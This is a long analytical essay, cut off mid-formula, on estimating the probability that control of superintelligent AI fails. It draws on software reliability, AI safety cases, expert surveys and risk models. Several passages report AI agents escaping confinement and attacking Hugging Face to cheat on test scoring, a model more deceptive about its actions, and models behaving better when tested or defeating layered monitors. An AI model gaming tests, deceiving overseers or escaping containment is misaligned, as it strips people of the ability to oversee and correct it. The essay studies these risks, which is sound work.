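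The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Programmers reason in similar ways, so they may well make mistakes on the same parts of a problem.

Such experiments can reveal dependence only when failures are fairly common. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Researchers could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

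Fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent after researchers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. But each successive bug causes failures less often, so finding the 23rd alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

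Littlewood and Strigini (1993) were similarly pessimistic in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They wrote that anyone who sets a numerical requirement needs a rigorous demonstration that the software meets it, but that developers don't usually supply one for the most critical software. A clean record is also weaker evidence of future reliability than people tend to assume. If we initially consider every failure rate equally likely, and a program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is only an even chance that it will get through the next 1,000.

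### How aviation certifies software anyway

Airliners have relied on software for decades, although nobody can show by testing that it meets the one-in-a-billion standard. Regulators therefore require manufacturers to calculate probabilities only for physical failures. For design errors, manufacturers have to show that they developed the software with enough care.

Regulators require more care when a failure could do more harm. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers of the most critical programs must trace every requirement through to the code and the tests, and have other people check much of the work. Their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if a program should allow reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests must show that it blocks reverse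 thrust when either condition alone is unmet.

None of this produces a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures of how developers wrote the software, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The paper adds that IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing but notes that testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

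Designers can also make software easier to check. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, advise planning for mathematical verification from the start and keeping the number of interacting parts low. Redundancy also helps, though nobody can say by how much.

Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, thought that very high dependability still couldn't be soundly demonstrated before software went into operation. Service history, the last source of evidence, isn't enough by itself either. If 1,000 planes fly a total of 90 million hours over 30 years and their software never fails, that record supports a failure rate of about one in 30 million per hour, which is roughly 30 times higher than the standard allows.

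So passengers trust their lives to software that nobody has shown to be as safe as the rules suggest. This has worked well, partly because regulators can act after a failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the type until Boeing had changed the software.

### What carries over to AI

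One part of the problem, getting enough hours of testing, is easier for AI and may be possible. Butler and Finelli assumed that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten flight computers at once. A large AI company might run a million copies of a model, which would together reach 3 billion hours in about four months.

Those hours are useful only if the system behaves in tests as it will in use. Unlike a flight computer, an AI model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could have a perfect record over 3 billion hours and still be dangerous. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that developers track whether models recognise tests and set limits that would block further work.

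Tests can also miss failures when no model is trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trained for long tasks and used internally by employees. It failed in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Building tests this way is good for improving a system, but the episode shows how hard it is to choose the right tests in advance. The hardest test to arrange is one in which the model really could take control, which is the case that worries MIRI most.

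Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether a program's answer is right often takes longer than producing it. If an AI writes 10,000 lines of code and hides a weakness in one of them, a reviewer who misses the weakness will record a success.

A system's safety record applies only to that system. In September 2026, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, TheZvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to proceed without permission. Even a spotless record for GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor guide to how GPT-6.1 Astra would behave. A system that keeps learning during use would be even harder to assess, because what it learns might make earlier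 trials less relevant.

Some of aviation's other methods carry over to AI better than others. AI companies can adopt careful procedures, but they train their models instead of writing them, so they can't trace a safety requirement to a particular line of code or keep the design simple.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several redundant layers of protection, including sandboxes that restrict what a model can reach and monitors that look for unsafe behaviour. If three layers each miss one dangerous action in 100, and they miss them independently, only one in a million gets past all three. But unlike a natural hazard, a clever model might look for a plan that defeats every layer at once. In the worst case, all three layers would miss the same actions, and one in 100 would still get through.

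Service history may be the most useful of these methods for finding small failures, which are common enough to count. It can't show beforehand that the first superintelligence will be safe, because people could collect the evidence only by taking the risk.

### Decisions that allow only one trial

Physicists have had to decide without such a history before. During the Second World War, some who worked on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the air and destroy the world. They couldn't test this safely, so they relied on calculation.

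Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later discussed the danger with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to her 1959 article, he would not have gone ahead if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Some later accounts give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been such a probability and said that igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

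The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945 and did not ignite the atmosphere. But equally able physicists could make serious mistakes about bombs. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, because the designers' model left out lithium-7's contribution, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached part of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

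Particle colliders raised a similar question. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American machine, might create a clump of "strange matter" that would gradually convert the whole Earth into the same material. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year.

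In 2005 Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found an error in this reasoning. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so the survival of ours doesn't tell us how often planets survive. They corrected for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year. The error turned out to be harmless, but the collider had been running for five years when they found it.

The Large Hadron Collider in Geneva prompted even greater confidence. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written an analysis of its safety, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. That is less likely than winning a ten-million-to-one lottery five times in a row. The physics may imply such a number, but nobody can be that sure they got the physics right.

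### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The overall chance also depends on how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely catastrophe is in that case.

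In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and even then we think there is only a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. The second term is still one in a million, about a thousand times larger than the first. With the same two assumptions, other reports would give these results:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk |
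|---|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | Just over 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

Better calculations within the same argument can't bring the risk below one in a million. Getting below that would take a more reliable argument, or a reason to think disaster is unlikely even if the argument fails.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The strange-matter analysis took about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

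It is harder to say how likely disaster is if the argument fails. A mistake in a proof that black holes are harmless doesn't make them dangerous. We have less reason to be relaxed about superintelligence, because a system that can outwit people would be dangerous if it had the wrong goals, even if our understanding of physics is correct.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything. Nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that we should take the one-in-a-billion report at face value, the remaining 10 percent still raises the risk to about one in ten million.

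Several independent arguments can support a lower failure probability than one argument can. The main safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to worry about black holes. They should evaporate. Any that didn't should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. There would be a danger only if all three arguments failed. But safety arguments by people with the same training may share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

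The formula also applies to arguments that control is impossible. Suppose we give such an argument a 70 percent chance of being sound, and give control a 20 percent chance of failing if the argument is unsound. The overall chance of failure is then 76 percent rather than 100. Yampolskiy's figure of more than 99 percent therefore requires almost complete confidence in his argument, or other strong reasons to expect failure.

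Doubt about an argument weakens his side much less, though. A one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed undermines a claim that the risk is one in a billion, but barely affects a claim that it is 99 percent. Someone who gives the impossibility argument only a 10 percent chance of being sound, and otherwise puts the risk at 1 percent, should put the overall risk at about 11 percent. But the argument deserves that 10 percent only if every step from the theorem to actual failure is plausible, so we can be nearly certain that Turing's proof is sound and still give the whole argument very little weight.

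### Proving safety relative to a model

Some researchers hope to do better than testing by proving that a system is safe. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and others propose this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

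For an AI that controls a chemical plant, the model might describe the tanks, pumps and reactions, and the specification might require the pressure to stay below a set limit. A proof could then cover every situation in the model, including ones that no tester would think of. It would also hold if the AI could tell when it was being tested, because it wouldn't depend on how the AI behaved in trials.

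Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the physical world well enough for such proofs to give strong guarantees against the major dangers. The plant is a relatively easy case. For an AI that talks to people or designs medicines, a proof would need a model of human behaviour or of the human body, as well as a definition of harm.

The Castle Bravo designers had a wrong model of a bomb, which is much simpler than a society. Suppose a proof shows zero risk, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model it relies on leaves out something important, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then one in 1,000. Russell proposed a yearly ceiling of one in 100 million for the risk of extinction. If the 10 percent figure stayed the same, meeting that ceiling would require the chance of a serious omission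 in that year to be no more than one in ten million.

The programme still has an advantage, because people can read, debate and correct a world model, but they can't yet read a neural network's goals. The programme may work well for narrow systems in settings that engineers understand, which is also where Yampolskiy expects control to be possible. It is much less likely to show that a superintelligence acting freely in the world has a tiny probability of failure.

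### What AI safety cases have shown

A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can combine all these kinds of evidence. It usually has to address the particular system, not just show that the developers followed approved procedures. The easiest safety case to make for an AI model is that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic has sketched safety cases that developers might make once that argument no longer works. The sketches assume a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, and might also be able to underperform on purpose in tests or undermine the people monitoring it. The safety case then has to hold up even if the model is working against it, a problem engineers don't face with a bridge. The sketches are unfinished and give no limits on the probability of failure, and Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee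 probably infeasible.

In September 2026, after its agents had escaped confinement again, OpenAI published guidelines on how to train models with rewards, and how to contain and monitor them. A live monitoring system would pause a training run automatically before it led to harm, and developers would keep records that the agents couldn't alter. The guidelines also call for written dissents and approval by senior leaders, including the head of safety.

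OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. This is weaker than a promise to make a safety case before each training run, which is how some people read the guidelines. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines also didn't cover the use of models after training, inside or outside the company.

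By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the containment system. The company says these requirements give it "greater confidence", which is not a failure rate. It also says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on containment during training.

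Twelve days later, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI can surpass human abilities until developers have shown that their safeguards are sufficient. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as supporters of a halt want, and developers can at least begin to measure how reliable their monitoring is. But a monitor that misses one in 1,000 dangerous actions in tests is far from a failure rate of one in a billion, and the actions it misses may be the ones a model has hidden best.

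TheZvi thinks OpenAI's September guidelines would be a great improvement if the company followed them fully, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting blocked attempts would help with the statistics, since estimates of rare disasters can be checked against smaller and more common ones, as Ord and colleagues recommend. For example, a company that predicts one escape in a million runs should have to explain that prediction if it has already blocked 20 escape attempts in the first thousand.

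## What estimates of losing control exist and how far they can be trusted

The theorems are consistent with any probability of control failure, so people have estimated it in other ways. They have asked AI researchers and forecasters, multiplied guesses about the separate steps to a disaster, and studied how present systems have failed. The published estimates range from less than 0.1 percent to more than 99 percent. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people are estimating different things, such as the chance of extinction within ten years or the chance of losing control at any time.

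### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, describes the latest round in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts ran that round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

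AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reports that the 25th percentile was 1 percent and the 75th was 25 percent, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

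This question covers more than losing control. It would also count if a dictator killed everyone with an AI that did exactly what he told it to. The question covers more than extinction too, because people can lose all their power and still be alive. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* mentions headlines saying that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says the group doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

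AI Impacts also words the question in two other ways, and each respondent gets one of the three versions at random. One of these names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause of the disaster. The other covers only the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, the median answer was 10 percent for the version about control and 5 percent for each of the other two.

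Those medians can't all be right. Any disaster caused by a failure to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so the first probability can't be larger than the second. Different people answered each version, so no single researcher was inconsistent. But naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine and therefore made it look more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same effect in the 1980s, when people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

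Wording mattered even more when AI Impacts asked about timing. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

AI Impacts has a good answer to the common complaint that people who worry about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. Its invitations don't mention risk, and 95 percent of the people who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Respondents who said they had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so a small group of activists can't have produced the result.

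Estimates still depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event about AI risk, asked nearly the same question before it began, gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent. A February 2026 survey of 59 people at a summit on existential risk found a median of 25 percent by 2100. AI Impacts avoids relying on people who attend such events by inviting researchers from the whole field, but it probably reaches too few of those at the leading companies, who now publish less. Its respondents also answered well before the incidents of 2026.

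*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models' training text very likely included earlier surveys, so their answer is more a repetition of those surveys than an independent estimate.

### What forecasters answer

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how well people predict things. It runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records on questions that resolve within a year or so. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert's answer depended on how fast AI had progressed by 2030:

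| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, which is close to superintelligence. The second row is therefore the relevant one for deciding whether to build it. An average over both rows would understate the risk, because it would include worlds in which nobody succeeds in building anything so powerful.

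FRI's event overlaps only partly with control failure. It would include AI agents shutting down the world's food supply, but also a war that generals fought with obedient AI weapons. It would not include an AI taking over quietly and permanently without killing anyone.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked a similar question in a 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 at about 2 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 12 percent. The institute then brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and some sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 percent.

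Past accuracy can't tell us whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts know a lot about AI systems but have no record of predicting artificial general intelligence. Superforecasters earned their record by predicting things like elections and oil prices.

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check, because some of them will come true or fail soon. FRI's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave more alarming answers. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion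 in losses, if companies and governments carried on as usual.

The study's 18 risks can't be added up into a total risk, because they surely aren't independent. One cyberattack could count under "dangerous capabilities", "weapons" and "competitive dynamics" at once. If the risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10 percent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in five years would be 85 percent. By the end of 2030, we will be able to see whether the experts were too gloomy.

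### Personal estimates

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed that the danger was real and gave a numerical estimate, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the estimates that followed. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports others from interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published. The table also includes the figures from Tegmark and Yampolskiy mentioned earlier, and one that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gave the BBC in December 2024.

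| Who | Event | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None reported | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown | Three years | 70% |
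| Max Tegmark | An all-powerful AI escapes control | None reported | 90% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Extinction | None reported | Over 99% |

These numbers are less comparable than they look. Williams's estimate assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so he might give a much lower one for the world he expects. Irving's has no time limit, and a 50% chance of extinction over 1,000 years is much less alarming than the same chance by 2030.

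Time spans also change when estimates are repeated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article refers to AI wiping out humanity "this decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) criticises the number but makes the same mistake, giving the deadline as 2030. A 10 percent risk is about 2.6 percent a year when spread over four years, compared with about 1 percent a year over ten.

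Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), but he gave no number. His statement is vaguer than Hubinger's but describes the event more exactly. Of these estimates, only his and Tegmark's are about control.

The people in the table are worth listening to because they have seen a lot of evidence about AI, and some have seen unpublished evidence, but they aren't a representative sample of any group. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more willing to talk, and that safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong, one of the interviewees, works at Google DeepMind and told viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. It is hard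 to know which way this would bias her, since an employee could gain from making the product sound either powerful or safe.

### Multiplying the steps

Some researchers try to improve on a single gut feeling by splitting the disaster into steps and estimating the probability of each one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated how likely each step was to happen by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

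| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---:|---:|
| People are able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI that plans and is highly capable | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
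| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5 percent, and later raised it to more than 10 percent. The fifth row is the chance of a permanent loss of control. Someone deciding whether to build the system should take the first two rows as given, because the decision is about what happens if people build it. This raises Carlsmith's original estimate from about 5 percent to about 10 percent.

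*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, calculates the chance that AI destroys humanity by considering four ways we might survive. AI might hit a scientific barrier before it becomes extremely powerful. People might ban the research. Extremely powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying us. Or people might reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to destroy us. Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed.

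Suppose someone gives the barrier a 20 percent chance of saving us, a ban 10 percent, good goals 60 percent and oversight 50 percent. The chance of destruction is then

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 14.4 percent

With these invented numbers, the chance of losing control rises to 20 percent if we leave out the first two steps and assume that people build the AI. The 50 percent chance that oversight works may also be too high, because oversight has to work in exactly the cases where the AI has bad goals and would be trying to defeat it. If the chance is 10 percent instead, the total for all the steps rises from 14.4 percent to about 26 percent.

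A person who gives each story an even chance gets a total of about 6 percent, while someone who gives each only a 10 percent chance gets 66 percent. The method doesn't settle who is right, but it shows where they disagree. An engineer who thinks the other person is too hopeful about oversight can then test oversight methods.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can also bias the estimate. Most people don't like to write down 99 percent for anything, so the more steps they have to estimate, the smaller the product becomes. Six steps at 80 percent each come to 26 percent. If someone splits each step in two and again writes 80 percent for every part, the answer drops to 7 percent, though the actual risk hasn't changed. If the steps are things that must all go right for people to survive, adding steps makes the estimated risk higher instead.

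Tegmark's 90 percent comes from a different kind of model. He and his students assume that weaker AI systems will supervise stronger ones, and that success depends on the gap between their skill ratings, which are similar to chess ratings. They extrapolated from simple contests between language models, such as debates and the party game Mafia.

### A narrow interval

A preprint posted in June 2026 contains the most detailed of these calculations, which also looks the most precise. The researchers estimate a 12.8 percent chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90 percent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 percent.

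They used a method from industrial safety. They listed six threats, gave each a starting probability, and multiplied it by the chance that each safeguard against it would fail. For an AI that hides its real goals, the sum is

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7 percent

The 20 percent figure is for the threat, and the others are for the failure of training that makes AI accept correction, of monitoring, and of alignment techniques. The six results add up to about 12.4 percent. The researchers then gave every input a range and had a computer pick a random value from each range 1,000 times. Their interval leaves out the highest and lowest 5 percent of the results.

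The interval is strangely narrow, given that the threat of hidden goals alone ranges from 15 to 30 percent. This is because the computer picked each of the 23 inputs separately, so an input that was too high was usually offset by another that was too low. For the same reason, the total of 23 dice rolls is nearly always close to the average.

Real mistakes about AI may not cancel out like that. If experts overrate one safeguard because they don't understand these systems, they probably overrate the others too. Setting every input to the bottom of the researchers' own range gives about 4 percent, and setting every input to the top gives about 30 percent. In the preprint's own test, moving only the six starting probabilities together gives results from 8.2 to 17.9 percent. The model also counts alignment techniques as a safeguard against three of the threats but draws their failure rate separately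 for each, as though they could work well against one threat and badly against another by chance.

The inputs are mostly guesses. The researchers give a 50 to 70 percent chance that people fail to confine an AI, and say they inferred it from informal games in which Yudkowsky, playing the AI, tried to talk a human guard into letting him out. For the chance that AI seeks power, they started from the 5 percent median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and arrived at 18 percent, though it is unclear how. They then note that their final figure agrees with expert surveys, which is to be expected because they drew on one of those surveys to produce it.

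The interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent measures how much the estimate changes when the inputs vary separately within ranges the researchers chose. It doesn't mean that the true risk has a 90 percent chance of lying in that interval. The researchers acknowledge that the inputs are subjective and that they assumed the safeguards were independent, but they wrongly treat the narrow interval as a sign that the result is robust.

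Even if the model is right, the 12.8 percent isn't a probability of catastrophe. About a fifth of it comes from people turning an obedient AI into a weapon, which isn't a control failure in the usual sense. The model's figures also imply that about 23 percent of losses of control lead to extinction, disempowerment or marginalisation, which puts the overall probability of those outcomes at roughly 3 percent. The preprint's average severity score of 1.85 out of 10 is low mostly because the formula multiplies by the 12.8 percent, and so counts the cases in which people never lose control. The preprint nonetheless presents the score as the severity once control is lost, and cites it as evidence that safeguards would limit the damage.

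### What the incidents of 2026 add

Actual failures are better evidence than guesses, and some were reported in 2026. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. According to SMARTmania's summary, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how their test was scored and to cheat on it. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that people had set up wrongly.

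The incident is closer to one failure by one large group than to 700 independent failures, because the agents were in touch with each other and one agent's bad idea could spread to hundreds. It would therefore be a mistake to divide 700 by 1,200 and report a failure rate of 58 percent.

Calculating a failure rate requires counting all similar tests, including the ones where nothing happened. One escape in ten tests would be far worse than one in 100,000. The count of failures may also be too low, since a company can only disclose the ones it notices.

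If temporary lapses count as control failures, then control has already failed in these incidents, and nobody can defend an estimate near zero. But none of the incidents was permanent, so they are much weaker evidence about the event Christiano fears.

How much these attacks should change someone's mind depends on how surprising they were. Suppose someone gave a 10 percent chance to the pessimistic view that training usually produces agents that cross limits when this helps them with a task. If she thinks such an attack was five times as likely on that view as on the optimistic one, she should raise her estimate to about 36 percent. If she thinks it was only slightly more likely, because the engineers had made an ordinary mistake with the confinement, her estimate should hardly change.

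A superintelligent agent might understand better what people want and leave Hugging Face alone, or it might do the same thing without getting caught. The agents in these incidents broke rules to get a good score, which fits MIRI's warning about harmless-sounding goals. But they weren't capable of taking over much, so the incidents can't show whether a stronger system would try to take over.

### Whether policy should use such numbers

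Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They describe three ways to arrive at a probability. Insurers count past events, such as house fires, and astronomers use a well-tested theory to predict an asteroid's path. The third way is to use judgement, and it is the only one available for extinction by AI, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to apply.

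Judgement can still produce good forecasts, as it does for the weather, but weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. With rare events, it is very hard to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1 percent chance, and none of them happens. The chance of that was 37 percent if her estimates were right, and 90 percent if the true risks were ten times smaller. So even after 100 predictions, nobody could be confident that she hadn't overstated the risks tenfold.

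Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a researcher's hunch isn't such a reason even when it is stated as a percentage. Shendruk similarly complains that "10%" sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim without data behind it.

Estimates of very small risks can depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which researchers gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

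An effect of that size would outweigh everything else. A 5 percent risk, reduced by a factor of a million and spread over 75 years, is about one in 1.5 billion a year. That is well below Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million, while the original 5 percent is far above it. AI Impacts replies that someone who means a tiny number would write 0 or 1 percent rather than 5. It adds that only one study has found the effect, and that people who have thought a lot about AI give slightly higher answers. These are fair points, but they don't show that the usual way of asking produces accurate answers.

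AI Impacts doesn't claim that its numbers are reliable forecasts. Its defence is that "there is not an alternative to making guesses about the future", because every policy depends on one. Whether a government lets companies build superintelligence or bans it, the decision implies a guess about whether the risk is low enough. Refusing to put a number on that guess only makes it harder for others to criticise.

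This is right, but it proves less than it seems to. A man who takes an umbrella to work shows only that he thinks rain is likely enough to be worth the bother, which could mean anything from 10 percent upwards. In the same way, a policy implies only that the risk is above or below some level. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore recommend resilience without estimating the risk, since resilience would be useful at almost any level of it. An estimate is harder to avoid when deciding whether to build superintelligence, because that decision depends on how high the risk is.

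Their objection also applies to low estimates. If Hubinger's 10 percent is only a feeling, so are the sceptics' 0.12 percent and Dean Ball's off-the-cuff 0.01 percent. Somebody who rejects all the estimates doesn't know the risk, and so can't conclude from this that it is small.

For some purposes the disagreement matters less than it appears to. One reader of Hanania's post thought that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for much the same response, trying to make the chance hundreds or thousands of times smaller. Even the sceptical group's 0.12 percent by 2100 works out at roughly one in 60,000 a year, about 1,600 times Russell's ceiling, so a regulator who accepted that ceiling would refuse permission on either group's figures. The disagreement would matter to a regulator who used the ordinary limit for a member of the public, one in 10,000 a year, because only the sceptics'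 figure is below it.

Low risk estimates may not support an argument against regulation, because the forecasters may be assuming that governments will step in. Some of FRI's forecasters said they expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before a large one could happen. If a government regulated less because of such a forecast, it would undermine the assumption that made the estimate low.

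## From a probability of failure to a decision about building

Knowing the probability of control failure isn't enough to decide whether to build superintelligence. Two people can agree that the probability is 10 percent and reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how much people would gain if control held or lose if it failed.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that control fails if people build. Let B be the benefit if control holds and L the average loss if it fails, both compared with never building, which counts as zero. The expected value of building is

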